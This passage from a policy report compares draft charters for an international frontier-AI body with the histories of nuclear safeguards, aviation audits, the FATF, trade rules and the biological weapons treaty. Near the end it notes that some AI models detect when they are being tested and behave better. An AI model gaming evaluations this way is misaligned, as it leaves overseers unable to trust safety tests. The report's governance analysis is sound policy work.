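| **Purpose** | Build safe AGI jointly | Prevent premature superintelligence | Control the risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Cooperation, standards and wider access |
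| **What it covers** | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, AI chips, some research | Training above a computing threshold | Civilian AI |
| **Who decides** | Member states, with votes in proportion to shares | A coalition led by the United States and China | A network of national AI institutes | Member states, under a voting rule not yet announced |
| **Power over developers** | Approve or refuse large training runs | Ban large training runs | Pause development after an audit | None announced |

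### Purpose, covered systems and members

A purpose clause can express a hope or set a legal test, and negotiators need to know which they are writing. MacAskill's draft defines a "secure" model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack. Probably no company could truthfully claim this today. The definition is sensible as an aim, but if a court applied it literally, the project could never release anything.

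The purpose clause limits what the body can do later. If the purpose were "to ensure the safe release of frontier models", a company could argue that the Hugging Face attack was outside the body's remit because it happened during a test. A purpose as broad as "the safe development of AI" would cover the attack, but it would also let an ambitious director claim powers that no government meant to grant.

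Whether to cover military AI is harder still to settle. The World AI Cooperation Organization's founders avoided the question by allowing its work on common approaches only for civilian purposes, according to a notice about the draft agreement on the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz. That makes signing easier for a country with secret weapons programmes. But hospitals and armies can use the same general-purpose model, so if a stricter treaty had the same limit, a government could exempt a training run by calling it military. MacAskill's draft closes this loophole by having no military exception, but that would make it much harder to win support from defence ministries.

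Drafters propose different members because they are trying to solve different problems. MacAskill proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. He would invite China to join later because he assumes the United States would refuse it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its central role in chip manufacturing, to make China more likely to join. He admits the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible route to any real international control.

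A full charter would have to settle which states are members. MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China, because a limit on training does little if either ignores it. The World AI Cooperation Organization includes many more countries from Africa and Asia, and China, but not the United States. A charter that included all these states would be the most useful and the slowest to negotiate.

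### Who decides, and by what majority?

Most international organisations have an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a secretariat under a director. For frontier AI, the hard part is authorising someone to act between meetings. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an assembly that meets once a year could only have discussed it afterwards. A charter could let the director order a temporary stop that lapses unless the council confirms it within, say, 72 hours. States would then be trusting one official with decisions that could cost a company a lot of money.

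MacAskill proposes a board of governors for countries that have contributed more than 1 per cent of the investment, but he does not say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1 per cent, and it would have no seat on the board despite being a founder.

His proposal allocates votes according to shares in the project. Out of every 100 shares, the United States holds 52, the eight other founders together hold 15, and countries in good standing hold 10. A country is in good standing if it has neither attacked a member nor tried to train very large models without permission. The project sells the remaining 23 shares in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

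Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model, amending the treaty or enforcing it, need two-thirds of the votes. The body of MacAskill's proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty text at the end omits this condition. The difference matters a lot in the following cases, which assume that countries have bought all 23 shares on sale and that every share held by a country carries a vote.

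| States in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, treaty text | Major decision, with the founders' condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and countries that bought shares | 75 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
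| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The United States can pass or block any ordinary decision alone. It can also block every major one, so nobody could amend the treaty or enforce it against the United States without its agreement. Under the treaty text, the other countries can block a major decision only with more than a third of the votes. The buyers and the countries in good standing have 33 votes between them, a third of a vote short, so they would need at least one founder to join them.

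Under the founders' condition, any four of the smaller founders can block a major decision, even though they would have only 7.5 votes if the eight hold equal shares. This condition is the strongest check on American power in the proposal, but it is not in the text that states would sign.

The position is worse at the start, before the project has sold any of the 23 shares. Only 77 shares would then carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. If major decisions require two-thirds of the existing votes, the United States could make them alone. The same would be true if companies bought all 23 shares, since companies cannot vote. Requiring two-thirds of all 100 shares would avoid this, but the draft does not specify which total to use.

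Kenya would have very little say in any of these cases. If about 190 countries were in good standing, its part of the reserved shares would give it roughly 0.06 of 100 votes. MacAskill defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the likely alternative is an AI industry that the United States dominates with no foreign votes at all. That may fairly describe American bargaining power in early 2026, but a charter can settle the voting rule clearly and still leave most countries with almost no influence.

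### Licensing, inspecting and stopping

If the body can license models, its charter must set a standard of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposing approaches. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an earlier AI treaty, want the developer to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Luca Righetti, who studies AI evaluations, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it. He therefore wants tests whose results would persuade people outside the field, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could create a biological weapon. A model that cannot answer the relevant biology questions probably poses little danger of this kind, but one that answers them well may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory.

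Who bears the burden of proof would decide many cases, because the evidence is often unclear. Britain's AI institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. This uncertainty would stop many models if developers had the burden of proof, but would let most of them through if the regulator had it. A charter that only requires "adequate testing" would leave whoever runs the body to decide who bears the burden.

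Some drafters would bar companies from developing the largest models. Tolga Bilge proposes a joint international laboratory for training runs above 10²³ FLOP and a ban on those above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in a proposal for a framework convention, set limits by risk, without numerical thresholds. An international laboratory would handle models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop those with an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. A single laboratory would be easier to inspect than a dozen companies, but it would have no competitor to limit the effects of an error or abuse of power.

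Under the conditional treaty, national institutes could pause development, so the charter would have to settle which institutes must agree to a pause. The step-by-step approach can put that question off. Suppose the British institute wants to pause an American model and the American institute disagrees. If one institute is enough, a government could use its institute to delay a foreign rival. If the home institute has to agree, the United States could veto any pause of an American model. A majority vote of the institutes would avoid both problems, but engineers would be voting on matters worth billions to their own countries.

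The charter would also have to give inspectors a right to enter and list what they may see. That list should include how AI systems are contained during testing, which the conditional treaty's security audits could cover. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would accept oversight to verify that the AI they train outside the project cannot do much to automate AI research. Inspectors would have to predict this before or during training, when even the developer may not know what the AI will be able to do.

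### Secrets, money and penalties

Giving inspectors more access also gives the body more information to protect. MacAskill would, if technically possible, encrypt the project's model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and give each founder a part. Nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, which would protect the founders from one another as well as from thieves. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the machines on its territory.

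An overseer would mostly handle other secrets, such as details of security holes. Kenya's officials need enough detail to protect their port, but a criminal could use the same details to attack another port that has not yet repaired its computers. A charter could require the body to send a short warning to everyone at once and a full technical report only to governments that protect secrets well enough. Poorer countries may need the full report most, but they would be more likely to fail that test.

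In MacAskill's proposal, members pay by investing and receive a share of the profits. Investors make sense for his proposal because he expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. A body that only inspects would have no profits to share. It could charge member states, but a large contributor could then threaten to stop paying. If it charged AI companies instead, its budget would depend on the industry it supervises and would fall whenever it stopped enough projects. With either source, the founders could fix contributions several years in advance so that nobody can cut them in response to a single decision.

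MacAskill relies mainly on trade for penalties. Countries in good standing can buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits. Members can also buy the most advanced chips. A country that loses its good standing loses the AI trade and its share of the profits. Like chip controls, these penalties would do little against the United States, which holds the majority of the shares and half of the project's computing power.

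The draft has no court, and members vote on enforcement as a major decision. Suppose Kenya complains that an American warning arrived two weeks late, and the United States replies that the incident was too minor to report. In a vote, the United States could defeat the complaint even if every other country agreed with Kenya. An independent panel could at least establish who was right. Making the panel's ruling binding would help Kenya more, but it would also make the treaty less attractive to the states most likely to lose such disputes.

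### Leaving the treaty and bringing it into force

Withdrawal clauses usually require a period of notice, which for frontier AI should be longer than a training run. If training a model takes 150 days and the notice period is 90, a government could announce its departure, let a company start a forbidden project and be free of the treaty before the model was ready. A longer period would keep inspectors in place until training ended. But a government that expects an emergency may not want to be bound for a year, and the right to leave quickly could persuade it to sign.

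MacAskill's draft includes no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty without one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Lawyers could argue for years about whether either condition is met. The project would also own valuable models and run data centres in several countries, so the text should specify what a departing member can take with it.

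Finally, the charter needs a rule for entry into force. A signature usually shows only that a government supports the text, and the duties begin after enough states have ratified it. China took almost four months to ratify an agreement it had proposed itself, and in November its foreign ministry was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running.

Requiring ratification by the United States and China would ensure that the body covered the most important companies from the first day, but it would also let either country prevent the body from ever existing. If any 30 ratifications were enough, the body could start sooner, but it might have no authority over any frontier company. States could let the body start with 30 ratifications and delay the most demanding duties until both the United States and China have joined.

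### Why settle all this first?

Powerful states may accept more intrusion if they know its limits in advance. An American company might let inspectors examine its test environments if a treaty forbade them to copy the model or share what they saw with a competitor's government. When a voluntary arrangement grows over time, the company has to guess what the next request will be, so it has a reason to refuse a first request it would otherwise accept.

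Another advantage of a charter is that it can apply the same limit to American and Chinese companies on the same day. In the step-by-step approach, each legislature decides when to act, so the company in the strictest country may bear costs that its rivals avoid. A government worried about losing a race may care more about whether the limit applies equally than about how strict it is.

The charter's supporters also argue that its enforcement would not depend on later goodwill. If a treaty had required testing when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, Britain could have taken the case to an independent panel.

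All three arguments assume a well-drafted charter that the important states have signed. MacAskill's proposal shows how much these two conditions can conflict, because the voting majority meant to persuade the United States to sign also lets it block any penalty against itself. A charter with a binding court and equal votes would protect Kenya much better if the United States joined, but the United States would have much less reason to join. Negotiating the charter first usefully reveals this conflict early but does not resolve it.

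### Do fixed thresholds age too quickly?

The most practical objection to a detailed charter is that its technical definitions may be out of date before it comes into force. Computing thresholds are the clearest case. They are popular because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set very different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, and MacAskill 10²⁷, which is a million times the lowest. For comparison, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020.

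Even a well-chosen compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model while staying far below a threshold of 10²⁵. Experts also disagree about what to count. A developer can add abilities through further training after the main run, or by letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold that covers only the main run would miss both.

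The most drastic proposal, in MIRI's draft, is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would keep a threshold useful for longer. But inspectors would have to monitor what scientists study as well as what data centres compute, which would be much more intrusive and probably harder to check.

The usual reply is that a charter should establish who can change the computing threshold and how often, rather than fix it permanently. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study these thresholds, think revisions may be needed every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil would have the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission adjust its threshold without a new law.

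This answers the objection about ageing well, but it weakens the promise of known limits. A government that signs would know the procedure but not which of its companies the rule will cover in five years. The procedure therefore needs as much care as the original number. In MacAskill's draft, the organisation can change the threshold, and this is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could apparently raise the limit by itself, and so exempt its own companies from approval, without amending the treaty.

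Negotiators could prevent this by letting a technical committee lower the threshold quickly while requiring a two-thirds vote, subject to the founders' condition, to raise it. If members could not agree, the stricter limit would stay in place. The United States might well object, since most of the companies a lower threshold would cover are American.

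## Have international bodies with modest beginnings grown stronger?

The step-by-step approach works only if states that accept a weak body now give it more power later. States have done this in nuclear energy, aviation, finance and trade, but not for biological weapons. It took at least forty years in each of those four fields except finance.

| | Powers at the start | Largest later increase | Time taken | Who bore most of the cost |
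|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear safeguards** | Inspection of items that a state agreed to submit | Access beyond declared sites, 1997 | 40 years | States without nuclear weapons |
| **Aviation** | Common standards, no audits | Mandatory audits of every national regulator, 1999 | 55 years | States with weak regulators |
| **Financial Action Task Force** | Non-binding recommendations | Public blacklist, 2000 | 11 years | Small financial centres and other non-members |
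| **Trade** | A provisional tariff agreement | Binding rulings on disputes, 1995 | 47 years | Developing countries |
| **Biological weapons** | A ban without inspectors | None | Over 50 years so far | No state, since none accepted inspections |

Only the Financial Action Task Force began without a treaty. The other cases are therefore better evidence about whether a body that starts with few powers can gain others than about whether states can safely create one without a written constitution.

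### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and nuclear material accounts, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards began as a condition of sale. After the UN considered the American Baruch Plan in 1946 but failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, exporters of reactors and uranium made buyers promise to use them peacefully. Some exporters also sent their own inspectors (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*).

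The IAEA's Statute, in force from July 1957, gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the material they safeguard. But Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, points out that a state does not accept any inspections merely by joining. It has to consent separately, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, so the Statute's strong inspection powers applied to almost no states at first. President Eisenhower had wanted the agency mainly to shrink American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, but Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of Eisenhower's four main tasks for the agency was likely to be carried out soon.

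The agency's first practical job, in 1959, involved a single research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of heat output. By the end of the decade they also covered larger reactors and plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel. The rules expanded without a scandal to prompt them, because more countries were buying nuclear technology and the sellers wanted assurances. The sellers found it convenient to hand their own inspections over to the agency.

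Inspectors could still check only the items listed in each agreement, so a state could legally keep other nuclear material from them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed this gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Governments agreed to this because they increasingly feared that many more countries would build the bomb, a concern Ireland had first raised at the UN in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on safeguards blank. Governments filled it in before signing, and a committee then took 82 meetings to write the model safeguards agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted no such duty, though they have since volunteered some facilities for inspection.

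Iraq had one of these comprehensive agreements, and its declared sites passed inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a secret weapons programme elsewhere in the country. The agency already had the right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but had not known where to look.

States had already seen some of this weakness. According to Mayhew (2023), members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards at their 1990 conference but did not formally adopt them. The discovery in Iraq then greatly sped up the work. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, and in 1993 the agency tried to use that right in North Korea, which refused. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a state declares much more about its nuclear industry and lets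 inspectors visit places beyond its declared facilities. By 2020, 136 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

Defenders of a charter can claim part of this success. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a study of how states negotiated the comprehensive agreement, treats the 1992 decisions as a return to the text's original meaning. On that reading, the agency grew in the 1990s partly by using powers that states had granted twenty years earlier. Under the old agreements, inspectors could already take environmental samples at declared sites and arrive unannounced. They needed new consent only for the more intrusive measures. If the negotiators of 1971 had written a narrower text, the agency would have needed new consent for much more after Iraq.

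IAEA safeguards still depend on states' consent, which is their main weakness. Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and in 2020 five states with nuclear facilities and comprehensive agreements had not negotiated one. Eight members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still lacked the basic comprehensive agreement in September 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. North Korea refused the special inspection, and later left the treaty and tested a bomb.

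### Aviation audits

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards. Each member promised to supervise its own airlines, but for half a century ICAO had no programme to check whether members did so.

The United States was the first to check whether other countries met ICAO's standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and the American press began asking who made sure foreign airlines were safe. In 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started assessing foreign regulators against the standards. This resembled the jurisdictional certification that some researchers now propose for AI, except that one powerful country did the certifying. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), the ratings were first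 linked to new rights to serve the American market in October 1995.

Of the first 50 countries the FAA assessed, it found 24 deficient, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. The United States ended air-service agreements with 11 of them and froze its agreements with the other 13. Critics called the programme punitive. The penalty is milder now but still expensive. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*.

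ICAO's audits began as a voluntary assessment programme that ran on donations and gave the results only to the state under review. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* records 67 assessments in two years, which confirmed a worldwide problem. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met and recommended mandatory audits. ICAO's assembly agreed without a vote in 1998, and the audits started in January 1999. Every state had to sign the same memorandum, with no changes allowed. The first three years were to cost $5 million for 185 countries, or about $27,000 each.

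ICAO also disclosed its audit results in stages. In 1999 it gave all members a summary of each audit, and from 2004 it gave them the full report and put a summary on its public website. In 2007 it began to warn every member about serious faults that a state had failed to fix. Probably few governments would have accepted all of this in 1995. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related work in 187 states (ICAO, 2025).

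The voluntary trial made mandatory audits acceptable, but governments whose airlines wanted access to the American market probably also had nothing to gain by avoiding them. Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's council, told Warwick that the organisation itself had initiated the move to mandatory audits, and its assembly had passed a resolution on weak safety oversight in 1992. Kotaite also disliked sanctions, because "boycotting a country will not make its airspace safe", and stressed helping countries fix the problems found. But by 1998 the United States was already grading foreign regulators and restricting their airlines. A government that expected an American inspection anyway had much less reason to resist an ICAO audit, and could hope that the audit would help it pass.

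### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force grew fastest. G7 leaders created it at their 1989 summit in Paris to study how to keep drug money out of banks. It started with 16 members and a temporary mandate. In 1990 it published forty recommendations, which had no legal force.

Its members then began to review one another's laws against the recommendations. In 1996 the task force used this process to put pressure on Turkey, a member that had still not made money laundering a crime. It publicly warned banks to take special care with Turkish business, and Turkey passed a money laundering law within about two months.

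In June 2000 the task force published a blacklist of 15 non-member countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Lebanon, the Philippines and Russia. The big economies had lost patience with places that attracted foreign money by not checking where it came from, and the list let them act without negotiating a treaty. Within two months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, members expanded the task force's work to include combating the financing of terrorism. Ministers made its mandate permanent in 2019, thirty years after its creation.

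The task force cannot fine anyone. Its list works through banks, which its standards call on to examine business with listed countries more closely. Suppose a London bank has a small customer in Nauru, which had licensed hundreds of banks with no real offices. Once Nauru is listed, each payment takes longer to check, and British regulators may punish the bank if it misses something. The bank can avoid both problems by dropping the customer, even if the customer is honest. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on the "grey list", the task force's milder warning, reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. But the effect of listing is hard to separate from the effects of other troubles such a country may have.

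The Financial Action Task Force is an uncomfortable model of accountability. The countries on its first list had no vote on the standards or on the decision to list them. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible rating for its rules on finding out who owns a company, but it stayed off the list because the task force's criteria require more than one such failure. Even if it had been listed, banks could hardly have stopped doing business with it.

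### The trade agreement that outlived its charter

Governments tried a charter and a smaller agreement on trade at the same time. In October 1947, while still negotiating a charter for an International Trade Organization, 23 of them concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to protect the tariff cuts they had just made. In March 1948, 53 countries signed the charter in Havana. It covered employment, investment, cartels and commodity prices as well as trade, and this breadth drew objections from many sides. The US Congress never approved it, and President Truman stopped seeking approval at the end of 1950.

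The GATT came into provisional force in January 1948 and stayed provisional for 47 years. It had no organisation of its own and borrowed its staff from the commission preparing for the trade organisation that was never created. Members could keep many older laws that conflicted with its rules. If one member complained about another, a panel of experts could rule on the case, but the losing country could block the ruling.

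The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) grew mostly through repeated rounds of bargaining, in which governments cut tariffs and gradually wrote rules on subjects such as dumping and subsidies. The change to binding rulings can be traced more clearly to the 1980s, when the United States increasingly decided for itself that other countries were trading unfairly and threatened them with tariffs. Those countries wanted an impartial judge, while the United States wanted rules on services and patents and rulings that a loser could not block. They agreed to a deal covering both sets of demands, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995. From then on, a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

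Developing countries had little choice about joining. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old agreement, so a country that refused the new one would have lost its trading rights in the two largest markets. Joining meant accepting stricter patent rules. India, for example, had to allow patents on medicines by 2005.

The failed charter is a good argument for starting with less, but negotiating it was still useful, because the GATT's negotiators took most of their rules from the draft's chapter on trade. The later increase in power was easier to reverse than it looked. After losing a number of cases under the WTO's binding dispute system, the United States began to block the appointment of new appeal judges. The appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often avoid the ruling by appealing.

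### Biological weapons: half a century without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but created no inspectors or organisation. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly information about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, the kind of modest reporting that the step-by-step approach recommends. For decades, fewer than half of them submitted a report in most years.

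In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme, and inspectors were uncovering similar work in Iraq. As with nuclear safeguards, members of the Biological Weapons Convention now had proof that the existing rules had failed. They studied methods of verification and from 1995 negotiated a protocol that would require declarations, allow visits to laboratories and create a permanent organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, but the government still opposed the protocol, and in December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

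The American objections had some merit. A legitimate vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may use much of the same equipment, and a violator can destroy a small culture before inspectors arrive. But negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had faced similar worries about industrial secrets, and that treaty provided for inspectors from the start.

In the years after talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed, its members added only a three-person office, set up in 2006 to support their meetings. In December 2022 they created a working group that could discuss verification again. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on a package that would have set up bodies for technical assistance and scientific advice and left verification for later. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce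 the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no inspectors, and its members are due to hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

### Fifty mechanisms that began as one rule?

Rosenbacke and colleagues claim that the pattern of small beginnings is much more general. They list fifty older accountability mechanisms, from the football referee and the ship's quarantine to the aircraft flight recorder and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They write that almost every one started as a single rule that one party adopted before the others agreed to it.

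The list does not test this claim. It gives each mechanism's name and basic idea, a reference, and the part of the paper's argument it illustrates, but not how the mechanism started, who started it or what happened next. Several entries also fit the claim badly. American and Soviet inspectors gained access to each other's missile sites through a detailed 1987 treaty between the two governments. The entry for "checks and balances" cites James Madison, who was defending a complete written constitution. The rule that scientific claims must be open to disproof is a philosophical idea, not an institution.

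The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples themselves and ranked them by how familiar they thought a general reader would find each name. A mechanism has to survive for a long time, or fail spectacularly, before the public knows its name. If a hundred towns had tried some modest rule in 1850 and 95 had dropped it, only the five that kept it would be likely to make such a list. A researcher would need to start with all hundred to estimate the chance that a small start leads to growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the examples are "purely illustrative" and are not evidence that arrangements from other fields will work for AI.

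The nuclear, aviation, finance and trade cases are all studied partly because those bodies grew. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined a less selective set of international economic organisations and judged only about half of them to be properly alive. Nearly two-fifths were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. She did not separate modest beginnings from ambitious ones, so her figures cannot show which kind of start is better, but they suggest that a body is more likely to become a zombie than its supporters expect.

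### What growth depended on, and where AI differs

Public failures helped strengthen several bodies, but they were not enough on their own. The biological weapons convention grew no stronger after Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin's admission or the anthrax letters. When Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the IAEA already had a permanent staff, working inspection methods and a board that could approve new measures. The convention had none of these. This supports creating a small body early, provided that it has permanent staff and a way to make decisions. A yearly meeting of diplomats probably could not use a crisis to adopt stronger measures.

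The arrangements that grew could also offer or withhold something states wanted, such as reactors, landing rights, bank transfers or lower tariffs. By contrast, no state lost access to anything valuable by neglecting the yearly reports on biological laboratories.

The most worrying pattern for AI is that the strongest states pushed to give international bodies more power when most of the burden fell on others. The nuclear powers exempted themselves from comprehensive safeguards, and the G7 began by blacklisting outsiders. The United States did accept binding trade rulings that could go against it, but it later disabled the appeals process. It also rejected the biological weapons protocol, which would have sent visitors into American laboratories and companies.

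For frontier AI, most of the burden would fall on American and Chinese companies. The United States was the main enforcer in aviation and one of the main enforcers in finance, but in AI it would be the main country inspected. The United States and China might still support a body that stops other countries from catching up, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a body could grow very powerful without inspecting the American and Chinese companies that matter most.

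AI also changes faster than nuclear safeguards have. Even the quick response to the discovery in Iraq took six years to produce the model protocol. A company that trains a new model every 150 days would get through about fourteen generations in that time. Carlson and colleagues consider it fortunate that the IAEA had some twenty years to develop its methods before the violations of the 1990s came to light. AI inspectors would have to learn while the models keep changing, and without a unit of measurement as dependable as a kilogram of uranium. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which a reactor cannot do.

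Growth through crisis also assumes the world can recover from each one. Regulators can ground an unsafe airline and a bank can freeze an account, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A small first undeniable failure, like the break-in at Hugging Face, may push states to strengthen a weak body in time, but if the first such failure is very large, a plan that relies on learning from it will have failed.

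A body for frontier AI would have one advantage over the IAEA, which had to obtain consent from well over a hundred governments. Only a few countries host frontier companies, so an agreement among those countries could cover most of the problem.

*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for AI bodies, warns that plans modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much the political setting has changed. States now often prefer to adapt existing institutions, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. That makes the Financial Action Task Force look like the most realistic model of the five, but it depends on thousands of banks that fear losing access to the dollar. The closest equivalents for AI are the companies that supply advanced chips and rent out computing power, and many of the most important ones are American.

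## Have full charters agreed at the outset worked?

Some full charters have worked, mainly when the strongest states had largely settled the hardest questions among themselves. Governments wrote the UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention in full before the organisations they created started work, and both organisations still operate. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy and the 1948 trade charter never took effect. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 and still have no treaty.

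| | What the parties already agreed on | Could others check compliance? | What the leading powers stood to gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Charter** | Most of the text, among the main wartime allies | Invasions are easy to see | Influence over world security, with a veto to protect them | In force in 1945, with few amendments since |
| **Baruch Plan** | The need for some control of atomic energy | Only with foreign inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Less than each expected from having its own bombs | No treaty |
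| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | A 1925 ban on use, and American and Soviet willingness to disarm | Yes at declared sites, less reliably elsewhere | Their rivals' disarmament and continued trade in chemicals | In force in 1997, declared stockpiles gone by 2023 |
| **Autonomous weapons talks** | Some elements of a possible text | Hard, because software can change what a weapon does | Little, in the American and Russian view | More talks until 2028 |

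### The UN Charter and the price of membership

American, British and Soviet officials drafted most of the UN Charter in the late summer of 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. Chinese officials joined a second, shorter round. The drafters could not agree on voting in the Security Council, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled it at Yalta in February 1945. Each of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France) could veto any substantive decision, but a member involved in a dispute had to abstain when the Council was only recommending a peaceful settlement.

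Delegates from 50 countries therefore had a nearly complete draft when they met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. They signed the Charter on 26 June, and it came into force on 24 October.

Smaller countries won some changes, such as a stronger General Assembly, but could not weaken the veto. Australia proposed removing it from votes on peaceful settlement and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft to show the other delegates that defeating the veto would destroy the Charter. The threat was credible because the US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War. The Senate approved the Charter, with the veto included, by 89 votes to 2.

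The leading powers risked little by joining an organisation that could not act against them. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The Council could not respond, even though the invasion was obvious without inspections.

The permanent members also protected their position against later changes. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members. States have amended the Charter only three times, most recently with effect from 1973, and only to enlarge a council or adjust a voting rule to match. The drafters provided for a general conference to review the whole text, but members have never held one. The UN shows that a charter can cause at least as much lock-in as the informal arrangements that defenders of an AI charter warn about. If an AI charter reserved seats for the countries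 that have frontier companies in 2027, those countries might still hold them decades after the companies had moved or closed.

The UN began with a full charter, but the text did not settle how the organisation would work. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, which became one of the UN's best-known activities. It does provide for agreements to place members' troops at the Security Council's disposal, but no member has ever concluded one.

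The San Francisco conference finished the UN Charter in a couple of months, but it started from the Dumbarton Oaks draft, which had taken a world war and several months of private negotiation to produce. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for an emergency convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month might be enough if the leading powers arrived with a draft as complete as the one from Dumbarton Oaks.

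### The Baruch Plan

A year after the San Francisco conference, the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up its new veto on atomic energy matters. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), has most of the elements of a charter, including powers, offences, penalties and a timetable.

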